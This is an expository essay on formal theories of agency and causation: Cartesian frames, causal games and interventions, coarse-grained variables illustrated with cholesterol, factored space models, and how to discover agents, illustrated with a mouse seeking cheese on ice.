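The team can ensure anything that either member can. If one of Ana's options guarantees an event whatever Ben does, the team can guarantee it by combining that option with either of Ben's. The team can also ensure that the vault opens, which neither member can ensure alone.

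### Sums and tensors

Two operations build larger agents from smaller ones. The sum of two frames represents an agent who chooses which of them to play. Its rows are the rows of both frames, and each column specifies what the environment would do in each case. The tensor represents two agents who work together freely. Its rows are pairs of options, one from each frame.

Each column of the tensor specifies what Ana faces for each choice by Ben, and what Ben faces for each choice by Ana. For every pair of choices, the two parts must give the same possible world. With the four worlds above, only one column meets this condition, so the tensor of Ana's frame and Ben's is the team's frame.

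If the only possible worlds are "open" and "shut", a second column appears, in which Ana faces a partner who holds no matter what Ben does, and Ben faces a partner who holds no matter what Ana does. The two accounts agree, because the vault stays shut for every pair of choices. But this column makes no sense as a description of the vault, and it takes away the team's control over whether the vault opens. Garrabrant's *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (2020) points out a similar problem in a prisoner's dilemma and defines versions of the sum and tensor that can delete such spurious environments.

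Sums also led to a mistake. Suppose Ana can choose between two vaults. The first needs both keys, and the second opens if either key turns.

| | First vault, Ben turns | First vault, Ben holds | Second vault, Ben turns | Second vault, Ben holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana turns** | open | shut | open | open |
| **Ana holds** | shut | shut | open | shut |

She can't ensure "open" at the first vault or prevent it at the second, so she controls the result at neither. But if she also chooses which vault to use, she controls whether the vault opens. She can keep it shut by going to the first vault and holding, or open it by going to the second and turning.

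*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* originally claimed that this was impossible, because the controllable events of a sum were just those of its two parts. The computer scientist Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments, using two matrices of letters with the same pattern as these two vaults, and Garrabrant deleted the claim. The corresponding claim about ensurable events is true, apart from a degenerate case, because ensuring an event takes only one row of the sum, and each row comes from one of the parts. Controlling an event takes two rows, which can come from different parts.

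Kumar also found a smaller error in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, where the proof was correct but the stated claim was trivial. The series also has machine-checked proofs.

### A price for turning the key

So far Ana and Ben have had no reason to choose one action over another. Suppose that turning a key lowers that person's payoff by 1, and that opening the vault raises each person's payoff by 3. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

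| | Ben turns | Ben holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana turns** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Ana holds** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed in the early 2000s, can represent this game, since each agent has decision and utility nodes of its own. The vault's diagram has these arrows:

- Ana's key → Vault ← Ben's key
- Ana's key → Ana's payoff ← Vault
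- Ben's key → Ben's payoff ← Vault

The two keys are decision nodes without information links, because neither employee sees anything before choosing. A Nash equilibrium assigns each agent a policy, possibly random, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

If Ben turns his key with probability q, turning is worth 3q − 1 to Ana and holding is worth 0. She should turn if q is above 1/3 and hold if it is below, and at exactly 1/3 she doesn't mind which she does. The same applies to Ben, so there are three equilibria:

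- Both turn, and each gets 2.
- Neither turns, and each gets 0.
- Each turns with probability 1/3, and each gets 0 on average. The vault opens with probability 1/9.

A single agent who owned both decisions and wanted the largest total would turn both keys and get 4. But if she started from "neither turns" and changed one decision at a time, she wouldn't get there, because turning only one key lowers the total from 0 to −1. The same problem arose with the head office and its drilling rig.

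### Forcing a key to turn

In Hammond and colleagues' framework, a causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent cause and effect under every set of policies, so it supports interventions. But the question "what would happen if someone forced Ana to turn her key?" has two meanings, depending on whether Ben can adapt his policy.

A post-policy intervention changes the game after the players have settled on their policies. A pre-policy intervention changes it before they choose, and they know about the change when choosing. Suppose Ana and Ben are at the "neither turns" equilibrium. If a manager forces Ana to turn and Ben doesn't know, he still holds, so the vault stays shut and Ana loses 1. If Ben knows, turning is worth 2 to him and holding is worth 0, so he turns and the vault opens.

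For this to work, Ben doesn't have to see Ana turn her key, or even act after her. Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction is about what the agents know when they choose their policies, not the order in which they move.

Mechanism variables, the extra nodes from Newcomb's problem, let one graph represent both kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention sets Ana's key, and a pre-policy one sets her decision rule. Ana's best rule depends on Ben's and his depends on hers, so arrows run both ways between their rules. Each rule has a "rationality relation", which lists the rules an agent might adopt in response to everything else. It is a relation rather than a function because several responses can be equally good, as when Ben turns with probability 1/3.

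Since there can be several equilibria, a question about the game can have several answers. The table gives the probability that the vault opens.

| | Both turn | Each turns with probability 1/3 | Neither turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Someone observes that Ana turned | 1 | 1/3 | can't happen |
| Someone forces Ana, Ben unaware | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Someone forces Ana, Ben aware | 1 | 1 | 1 |

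Observing that Ana turned her key rules out the third equilibrium, but forcing her to turn it doesn't. In the last row, it doesn't matter which equilibrium held in the original game, because the new game has only one.

Observing a rule is also different from imposing it. Ana doesn't turn her key with probability 1/2 in any equilibrium, so what happens when someone observes her following that rule is undefined. If the manager imposes the rule and tells Ben, turning his key is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 to him, so he turns it and the vault opens half the time.

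Hammond and colleagues' own example is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, can go to university before applying to a firm. University lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and a job raises either's by 5. The firm sees the worker's education but not her temperament. If someone forces her to go to university without the firm's knowledge, her expected payoff is between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this, it can't infer temperament from a degree. Its best choice is then to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

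Forcing a player in secret can do much more damage. Vonk and colleagues describe a country that threatens to retaliate if an adversary attacks. If it retaliates, each loses 1,000. In one equilibrium, the adversary attacks and the country, which was bluffing, loses only 1. Suppose something forces the country to carry out its threat. If the adversary knows this, it doesn't attack, and the country gains 1. If it doesn't know, it attacks and both lose 1,000.

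Counterfactual questions require an assumption about how people randomise. Suppose Ana's rule was to turn with probability 1/3, and she held. Would she have turned if her rule had been to turn with probability 1/2? If she picks a random number between 0 and 1 and turns when it is below her chosen probability, then her number was at least 1/3, since she held, and the chance that it was below 1/2 is 1/4. Hammond and colleagues instead assume that a random choice under one rule carries no information about the choice under another, so the probability that she would have turned is 1/2. This is their default when nothing more is known, because the equilibrium gives the probabilities of her choices but not how she randomises.

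### Who knows about the change

With only pre-policy and post-policy interventions, either every agent knows about a change or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to know about any subset of the changes.

Suppose Ana and Ben are again at "neither turns", and the bank offers Ana a bonus of 2 for turning her key. Turning is now better for her whatever Ben does.

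| Who knows about the bonus | What they do | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | neither turns | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | only Ana turns | 1 | 0 |
| both | both turn | 4 | 2 |

The middle row is the one that the earlier framework couldn't express.

Mishra and colleagues define four primitives: changing how an ordinary variable depends on others, changing a mechanism variable, adding an ordinary variable, and removing one. They prove that each primitive is a valid intervention and that every intervention is a combination of them. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because one can always add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and then set the decision rules' relations.

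The more useful result is that, whatever each agent knows, one can arrange the changes in a sequence, undoing some where necessary, so that each agent's view of the game matches the game at some stage. Before making each change, one fixes the policies of the agents who will learn nothing further. For the bonus that only Ana knows about, one fixes Ben's policy in the original game, adds the bonus, and then finds Ana's best response. The general calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out, and Mishra and colleagues use only small examples.

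One of these shows how a reward that only one player knows about can lower the players' expected total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. The rules then change so that both players get 0 for mutual cooperation, but only Alice knows. She now sees two equilibria, while Bob still sees only mutual defection. If she picks between cooperating and defecting at random and Bob defects, their expected total is −4.5, compared with −4 before the reward. If she always defected, the total would stay at −4.

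Interventions can also remove the need to think about another player. If someone forces Ana to turn her key regardless of her rule, her rule no longer matters to Ben. Mishra and colleagues use such side effects to measure how robust a dependence between players is, by finding the smallest number of variables one would have to intervene on to break it.

### Commitment in a frame and in a game

Commitment has different consequences in the two formalisms. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. In each payoff pair, the leader's payoff comes first.

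| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader in both columns, so the only equilibrium is T and L, which gives her 2. If she commits to B and the follower knows, he switches to R and she gets 3. She can do better still by committing to a random choice. If she plays T with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so he is willing to choose R if p is at most 2/3. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is about 3.67 at p = 2/3, assuming he chooses R when he is indifferent.

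A secret commitment to B makes her worse off. The follower still chooses L, and she gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 here, which is a slip, since 2 is her payoff from T and L in their own table.)

In the leader's frame, committing to B deletes the row with payoffs 2 and 4 and leaves the row with payoffs 1 and 3, which is worse in both columns. Deleting rows never lets an agent ensure a new event, so the frame can't explain why anyone would commit. The leader gains only because the follower moves to another column, and a frame doesn't predict which column will occur.

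When Ana commits to turning her key, the column "Ana holds" disappears from Ben's frame, an operation called assuming. Ben now controls whether the vault opens. The frames show that her commitment gives him this power, but only the game gives a reason to expect him to use it.

Adding probabilities alone wouldn't fix this. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to future work, and the simplest version would give each column a fixed probability. Ben would then be as likely to turn after Ana's commitment as before it, as in a post-policy intervention. The columns could instead be Ben's possible ways of responding to her policy, including "turn if and only if Ana has committed to turning". The frame could then represent his reaction, but someone would still have to work out from his payoffs that this column is the likely one.

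Causal games have the opposite limitation, because the list of agents is part of a game's definition. In the game between Ana and Ben, the team is not an agent. A modeller can draw a second diagram in which one agent owns both keys, but the formalism defines no relation between the two diagrams that makes Ana part of the team. The four primitive interventions change variables and rules but don't combine two agents into one.

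This bears on whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, a question Garrabrant and colleagues hope frames will clarify. When neither turns a key, Ana and Ben are each doing the best they can given what the other does. But judged as a single agent by its total payoff, the team has chosen 0 when it could have had 4. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, the group and its members usually rank the same alternatives. In the vault example, the team and its members have different options, because only the team can choose to open the vault.

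## Lowering cholesterol: variables at different levels of detail

We can describe variables at different levels of detail, just as we could describe the people who held the vault keys as one agent or two. A blood test may report total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. High LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while people with high HDL have a lower risk. (Whether HDL itself protects them is less certain, but suppose it does.) A treatment could lower the total by lowering either kind, so setting total cholesterol to a given level has no single effect on that risk.

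### Three answers to one intervention

Suppose that each kind is either low, which counts as 0, or high, which counts as 1. The total is then 0, 1 or 2. Suppose also that the risk of heart disease is

| | HDL low | HDL high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **LDL low** | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **LDL high** | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Half of all people have high LDL and a quarter have high HDL, independently.

A patient has high levels of both, so her total is 2 and her risk is 0.12. Her doctor wants to bring the total down to 1. In a structural causal model, the natural graph has the arrows

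- LDL → Total ← HDL
- LDL → Disease ← HDL

The intervention do(Total = 1) doesn't change LDL or HDL, so her risk stays at 0.12. Total is then 1 while LDL and HDL are both high, a combination no treatment could produce.

The doctor could avoid this by leaving out the two kinds and using the graph Total → Disease. Among people whose total is 1, those with only LDL high outnumber those with only HDL high three to one, so the group's risk is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.16. In this graph, do(Total = 1) raises the patient's risk from 0.12 to 0.16. But a treatment that lowered her LDL would reduce her risk to 0.04, and one that lowered her HDL would raise it to 0.20. The figure of 0.16 is right only for a treatment that leaves only LDL high three times as often as it leaves only HDL high.

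"A total of 1" covers two conditions with different risks. The clinic's records were misleading because severity affected both treatment and recovery, which the doctor could correct for, but here there is no common cause to correct for. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, credit Spirtes and Scheines with the general argument that intervening on a composite variable has no clear meaning.

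### Two diets with the same total

A Cartesian frame has options that may or may not guarantee a given total cholesterol level, but no intervention on the total itself. Suppose the patient can follow a diet that lowers her LDL, one that lowers her HDL, or neither. Each column is a way her health could depend on what she eats, with its probability in brackets.

| | always ill (0.04) | well only on the LDL diet (0.08) | ill only on the HDL diet (0.08) | never ill (0.80) |
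| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **no diet** | both high, ill | both high, ill | both high, well | both high, well |
| **LDL diet** | HDL high, ill | HDL high, well | HDL high, well | HDL high, well |
| **HDL diet** | LDL high, ill | LDL high, ill | LDL high, ill | LDL high, well |

(As with the types of patient at the clinic, these columns assume more than the risks alone imply.)

The event "her total is 1" is controllable, because either diet guarantees it and eating as usual rules it out. The rows for the two diets differ in their risks.

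The ambiguity appears when we describe the worlds in less detail. Let p be a function from a detailed set of possible worlds W onto a less detailed set V. The coarsening map turns a frame (A, E, ·) over W into a frame (A, E, ⋆) over V, where

a ⋆ e = p(a · e)

It keeps the options and environments and replaces each entry of the matrix with its less detailed version. If p keeps only the total, the entries are 2 in the first row and 1 in the other two. The rows for the diets are now identical, and so are all the columns, so deleting duplicates leaves two options and one environment. At this level, the diets are a single option, lowering the total.

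If p keeps the total and whether she falls ill, the diets stay distinct because they differ in the two middle columns. This suggests a test for whether "set the total to 1" is a well-defined act with respect to illness. All the options that guarantee that total should become duplicates when the worlds record only illness, but the diets remain distinct, so they fail the test.

Coarsening can also merge columns, as in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues. Someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment determines whether the fruit is an apple or an orange and whether chocolate is available. She enjoys both fruits equally. If the worlds record only how much she enjoys her snack, the four environments reduce to two, with and without chocolate.

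That merger is harmless, but the one with the diets isn't. Savage worried about what could guarantee that the best act in a simplified decision problem would still be best in a more detailed one. A doctor who models only total cholesterol, and wants it low, has no reason to prefer one diet to the other and prefers either to no diet. In the detailed frame, the HDL diet is the worst of the three options.

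Returning from coarse worlds to detailed ones requires a choice, since a total of 1 could stand for either condition. Frames can assign this choice to the environment. The coarse options "lower the total" and "leave it" then become

| | lowering it lowers LDL | lowering it lowers HDL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **lower the total** | HDL high | LDL high |
| **leave it** | both high | both high |

This frame seems to represent the doctor's instruction reasonably well. The patient controls her total cholesterol but not her LDL, and something outside the model decides which kind falls. Coarsening this frame gives back the coarse frame, apart from duplicates. It differs from the original frame, in which she could choose between the diets.

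### Thinking makes the machine hot

If an event makes sense at both levels of description, it is controllable at one level exactly when it is controllable at the other. The same is not true of observability. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in the series on frames, gives the example of an AI that receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses energy and heats the machine. The AI can also waste energy without using the result, which gives it six strategies in total.

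| | number is prime | number is not prime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **think, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **think, answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **say "prime" without thinking** | right, cold | wrong, cold |
| **say "not prime" without thinking** | wrong, cold | right, cold |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

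The AI can't observe whether the number is prime. To observe this, it would need an option that has the same result as "say 'prime' without thinking" when the number is prime and "say 'not prime' without thinking" when it isn't. No row does this, because it would have to give the right answer and stay cold in both columns.

Now suppose we leave temperature out of the worlds. Then the last two rows duplicate the two above them, and the remaining four include every way of responding to the number. The AI therefore observes whether the number is prime, although neither the machine nor the number has changed.

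Coarsening the worlds never removes an observation in this way, because an option that gives exactly the same worlds as the one it copies still matches it after both lose the same details. Refining the worlds can remove an observation, because a conditional policy may leave traces that a constant policy doesn't.

The six strategies have the same structure as the oil wildcatter's ten. Two skip the test, and the other 2 × 2 = 4 run it and either respond to the result or ignore it. If the AI commits to getting hot, it observes whether the number is prime even in the detailed frame, just as the wildcatter observed the latent result once she committed to testing. By contrast, the umbrella carrier who looked outside observed the rain only because the worlds in her frame didn't include whether she looked.

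Treating an earlier decision as part of the environment, as we did to recover time from the wildcatter's table, rearranges the possible worlds in a frame but keeps them all. Some hot worlds and some cold ones remain, so this can't have the same effect as ignoring temperature.

An influence diagram avoids this dependence on detail by treating whether to think as a separate decision, with a report that the AI receives only if it thinks. The modeller has to decide in advance to give thinking its own node.

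### Which acts are interventions?

The two diets show that a causal graph leaves open how to match acts in the world with interventions in the model. Johnston and colleagues illustrate this with an author who wants her next book to sell as many copies as possible. Her causal model, learned from data, has three variables: the book's sales, its genre as the bookseller classifies it, and the average sales of her earlier books. For an author with her record, the model gives higher expected sales under do(Genre = romance) than under do(Genre = science fiction).

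But an author deciding to write a romance is different from the bookseller filing her book under romance. She may have written only science fiction and be bad at romance. She could also write pure science fiction designed to make the bookseller's algorithm label it a romance. Both approaches set the variable to the same value, but it would be surprising if the two books sold equally well.

Body mass index has the same problem, since diet, stomach surgery and amputation all lower it. Pearl argues that no model can predict what an act will do until someone specifies which variables it affects and how. Johnston and colleagues find this too strict. A new diet also changes which supermarket aisles a person visits and how the kitchen smells, and nobody has to rule out each such effect before concluding that losing weight will help an overweight person's heart.

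Johnston and colleagues start from a decision model, which gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each option but no probabilities for the options themselves. They then look for assumptions under which an option would behave like an intervention. One candidate is that the outcome depends on some input in the same way after the decision-maker acts, whatever she does, as it did in past records. Dawid's missing arrow from the regime to recovery expresses a similar assumption. Johnston and colleagues prove that their assumption would make a large enough set of past records interchangeable with experimental results, which is usually too much to expect.

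The alternative is "precedent", which means that everything the decision-maker might do has already happened in the circumstances she might face, and the records include the consequences, though she may not know which records belong to which act. Precedent alone doesn't justify treating her options as interventions on a particular variable, but it does when combined with a conditional independence that shows up in the data and a technical condition that holds if causal mechanisms aren't finely tuned to one another. Other novelists have switched genres, so the author's ordinary options probably have precedents, but the trick on the algorithm probably doesn't.

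*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to introduce a deeper problem. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia claims that A causes B, and predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. He tries other ways of setting B to 5 until one leaves A's distribution unchanged, and she declares her prediction confirmed.

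It could hardly have failed, because if "intervening on B" means setting B without changing the distribution of A, then A's distribution will stay the same whichever way the arrow points. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that belief in the same way. With Omar's data, that person would expect A to have mean 2.5 once B is 5, and could dismiss every act with a different result as an intervention on both quantities.

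Jørgensen and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose an act counts as an intervention on a variable whenever it changes how that variable depends on its parents and leaves the other dependencies alone. Then every causal Bayesian network with the right probabilities for the undisturbed system is also correct about interventions, and no experiment can refute it. They also prove that any way of matching acts to interventions that meets four intuitive requirements is circular in this sense. They then examine five ways that aren't circular but may violate a requirement.

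The cholesterol model Total → Disease illustrates the circularity. The model implies a disease risk of 0.16 after do(Total = 1). If the LDL diet gives a risk of 0.04 and the HDL diet gives 0.20, the model's defender can say that neither diet was a pure intervention on total cholesterol, since each also changed how disease depends on the total. To make the model refutable, she has to say beforehand that a particular diet will count as do(Total = 1).

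A Cartesian frame avoids this difficulty because its rows are the acts themselves, but whoever builds it must already know what each act would lead to in each environment. If a causal model's interventions match real acts, researchers can use it with old records to predict the result of an act that nobody has listed.

### When one variable is a function of others

The first cholesterol graph had another defect, which has nothing to do with interventions. Suppose a cheap meter measures the total with some random error:

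LDL → Total ← HDL, Total → Reading

Three facts hold in this model:

- Given the total, LDL and HDL carry no further information about the reading.
- Given LDL and HDL, the total carries no further information about the reading, because they already fix it.
- The reading does depend on LDL, HDL and the total.

No graph can represent all three facts through d-separation. By the intersection rule, which d-separation obeys, if Y separates X from Z and X separates Y from Z, then X and Y together are separated from Z with nothing given. A graph that represented the first two facts would therefore contradict the third. The graph above does not represent the second fact, because an arrow joins Total to Reading and no set of other nodes can block it.

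*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for the mean of several variables and a noisy measurement of that mean. The argument applies whenever a model contains both detailed variables and a summary of them, such as the particle energies and temperature of a gas. Ordinary probabilistic independence doesn't satisfy the intersection rule when some combinations of values are impossible, and a variable that is a function of others always makes some combinations impossible.

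### Factored spaces

Their replacement for the graph is a factored space, a finite set of possible worlds written as a product of components:

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ

Each world is a list with one entry from each component. A probability distribution factorizes over the space if the components are independent, meaning that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Every variable is a function on the worlds, and total cholesterol is a variable just as LDL and HDL are.

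We can model the patient's case with four components: LDL, HDL, the meter's error, and luck, meaning everything else that determines whether she falls ill. The history of a variable is the smallest set of components that fixes its value.

| Variable | History |
| --- | --- |
| LDL | LDL |
| Total | LDL, HDL |
| Reading | LDL, HDL, error |
| Illness | LDL, HDL, luck |

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no component in common. LDL and HDL are structurally independent, but LDL and total cholesterol are not. Histories also order variables in time. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so LDL comes before total cholesterol, which comes before the reading.

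Conditioning on an event C needs more care, because C can link components that were independent. If C is the event that the total is 1, then LDL is high exactly when HDL is low. The history of X given C is the smallest set J of components that meets two conditions:

- The components in J fix the value of X in every world in C.
- C doesn't link J to the remaining components. That is, C contains every combination of an assignment to J that occurs in C with an assignment to the rest that occurs in C.

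X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value have no component in common.

Given a total of 1, the history of LDL contains both LDL and HDL, since C links them. The history of the reading contains only the error. LDL and the reading are therefore structurally independent given the total, which is the first of the three facts. If we know LDL and HDL instead, the total is constant, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of everything. This is the second fact, which the graph does not show.

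The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the space. It is easy to prove that structural independence implies independence in all these distributions, because variables that depend on separate independent components must be independent, but the converse is hard. A further result is that the independence only needs to hold throughout some small region of distributions. This is because independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the components, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

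So structural independence excludes independence that holds only by coincidence. If two coins are fair, the first is independent of whether they match, as in the contest where matching coins won a prize. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the coins match with probability 0.51 when the first lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin instead, which would leave the independence intact.) The first coin belongs to the history of "match", so the two are not structurally independent even when both coins are fair.

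The definitions also explain why do(Total = 1) has no definite effect on illness. Given a total of 1, the histories of LDL and illness overlap, so the total doesn't separate illness from LDL and HDL. The total does separate the reading from LDL and HDL, so setting the total to 1 has a definite effect on the reading, which is the same for any diet that works through LDL and HDL alone.

### From a graph to a factored space

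Every causal graph has a corresponding factored space. For each node and each combination of values its parents could take, there is one component, which holds the value the node would take in that case. The clinic's graph gives seven components:

- one for severity
- two for treatment, one for each level of severity
- four for recovery, one for each combination of severity and treatment

Each of the seven components has two values, so there are 2⁷ = 128 worlds. To find the outcome in a world, we read off the severity, use it to select the treatment component that applies, and then use the severity and treatment to select the recovery component. The probability that a component has a given value is the probability that its node has that value given the corresponding values of its parents. For example, a severe patient who receives treatment recovers with probability 0.6.

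Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this translation preserves everything the graph represents. A distribution fits the graph exactly when the factored space is a model of that distribution. Two sets of nodes are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first comes strictly before the second in the order of histories. The reverse translation can fail, as it does for the cholesterol meter.

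The translation also adds an assumption. It uses one component for whether a severe patient would recover with treatment and another for whether the same patient would recover without it, and it treats the two as independent. Read literally, this gives an exact figure for how many patients the treatment helps, which the clinic could not determine. The share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 among severe patients and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 among mild ones, for an average of 0.27. The data are consistent with any share from 0.15 to 0.40. Hammond and colleagues made the same kind of assumption when they treated Ana's random choices under two different rules as unrelated. The assumption does no harm if we ask only about variables in the graph, but the figure of 0.27 depends on it and is not a finding about patients.

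### Separate models for separate levels

Causal abstraction, a rival way to handle levels of detail, gives each level its own causal model and relates the models by a transformation. For cholesterol, the detailed model has LDL, HDL and disease, and the coarse one has total cholesterol and disease. A natural requirement is that intervening and then coarsening give the same result as coarsening and then intervening. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because lowering LDL gives 0.04 and lowering HDL gives 0.20, but the coarse model has only one intervention to match both.

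Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction separates models from transformations because one graph can't hold both a variable and its summary. A factored space can hold both, so one can ask whether a detailed variable at one level is independent of a summary at another. For a doctor who only wants to know whether total cholesterol is a safe target, causal abstraction seems to give the more direct answer, because its test is about interventions.

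### Where the components come from

Factored space models restate the theory of finite factored sets that Garrabrant published in 2021. In a podcast interview that year, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he explains that the theory grew out of dissatisfaction with Cartesian frames. A frame is built from pairs of an option and an environment, on the assumption that either can change while the other stays the same. Garrabrant wanted to know what that assumption meant.

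In the new terms, a frame is a factored space with two components, the agent's option and the environment. The possible world is a variable computed from them. An event is unresponsive to the agent's choice exactly when its history doesn't include the option.

Another construction adds probabilities to a frame by turning it into a generalised model, which consists of a set of features, a set of combinations of their values, and a probability measure Q on those combinations. For a frame, the features are the option a, the environment e and the resulting world w, and Q(a, e, w) is zero exactly when w is not a · e. If the patient is equally likely to choose each of her three options, the probability that she follows the LDL diet and the environment is "never ill" is 1/3 × 0.80, or about 0.27. Many measures fit the same frame, and converting the model back to a frame discards Q. Structure-preserving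 maps between frames correspond to maps between the models, and coarsening a frame corresponds to coarsening its model.

Features can show what a coarser description leaves out. Suppose someone decides whether to go for a walk and whether to think about green or red, while there may or may not be bears outside. Her four options and two environments give eight worlds, or four if the worlds don't record the colour. In the four-world version, colour is a feature of her options but not of the worlds. The construction has a drawback for decision theory because it requires every option to have a positive probability, whereas an influence diagram, by design, assigns no probabilities to the options at a decision node.

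Garrabrant's main complaint about causal graphs is that they treat variables as real things beyond the information they carry. If two variables are exact copies, he sees no sense in asking which of them a third one depends on. He told AXRP that this matters most when an agent reasons about itself. A Go player predicts the result of a move, chooses the move because of the prediction, and so brings about the result. If the prediction and the result are a single variable, the graph has a loop. If the prediction is a coarser version of the result, it can come earlier, because everything in the history of a summary is also in the history of what it summarises. This is still more a hope than a worked-out theory, and a prediction that is sometimes wrong isn't strictly a summary of the result.

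The main theorem fails without the finiteness assumption. In an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses, for example, the events that every toss lands heads and that every toss lands tails are always independent, because at least one has probability zero whatever the coins' biases. But each event depends on every toss, so their histories overlap completely.

Garrabrant hopes that data can help identify the right components. His example, a variation on an old philosophical puzzle, uses numbers that are 0 or 1 and either blue or green. A number is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. If a number's value is independent of its colour, it generally isn't independent of its grueness, which suggests that colour is the more basic property.

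The same reasoning works for cholesterol. Suppose a laboratory records whether each person's LDL is high or low, and whether their HDL is at the same level. The two levels match in 25% of people with high LDL and 75% of people with low LDL, so "match" is a poor choice of component because it depends on LDL. HDL can be calculated from the two records and is independent of LDL, so replacing "match" with HDL gives independent components.

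But if exactly half of all people had high HDL, whatever their LDL, then LDL and "match" would be independent too, and both factorizations would fit the data. More generally, any distribution has a trivial model with a single component and may have many others. Garrabrant describes a factorization as choosing a preferred set of variables from which to build the rest.

The choice affects what it means to change one component and leave the others alone. Suppose a treatment lowers LDL in the patient with high levels of both kinds and changes no other component. If the other component is HDL, her HDL stays high and her risk falls to 0.04. If the other component is "match", her HDL has to fall along with her LDL, and her risk is 0.08.

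## A mouse and its cheese: finding the agent in a system

In the earlier cases, we knew from the start who the agents were. The doctor chose treatments, and Ana and Ben chose whether to turn their keys. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask in *Discovering Agents* how an experimenter without this knowledge could work out which parts of a system make choices and what those choices aim at.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug made for the job. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

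The definition depends on what a system would do in different circumstances as well as what it actually does. Under an earlier proposal, a system is an agent if naming a goal makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this could count a rock as an agent. The proposal also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because naming a goal can't shorten a description that is already as short as possible.

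### The mouse on the ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is

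Direction → Position → Cheese

If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter can change the ice, where the cheese usually is, or both.

| | Going right | Going left | Best direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
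| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A ball that always starts to the right would do as well as the mouse in the top row, but only the mouse would change direction in the middle two rows.

The mouse needs a way to find out about the changes, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice repeatedly. A change that lasts for many trials is an intervention on a mechanism variable, like those in Newcomb's problem, and the mouse can adapt to it. But it can't adapt if someone moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has settled into a habit. Similarly, when the manager forced Ana to turn her key, Ben could adapt only if he knew.

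### From experiments to labels

The procedure has three steps.

1. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, hold everything else fixed and vary one of the two. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it.
2. Mark some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects, but stops responding once V is cut off from everything it affects.
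3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility. The remaining variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The table above shows two arrows into the mouse's decision rule, one from the mechanism for Position (the ice) and one from the mechanism for Cheese. If the experimenter feeds the mouse at random, wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from Position's mechanism isn't terminal.

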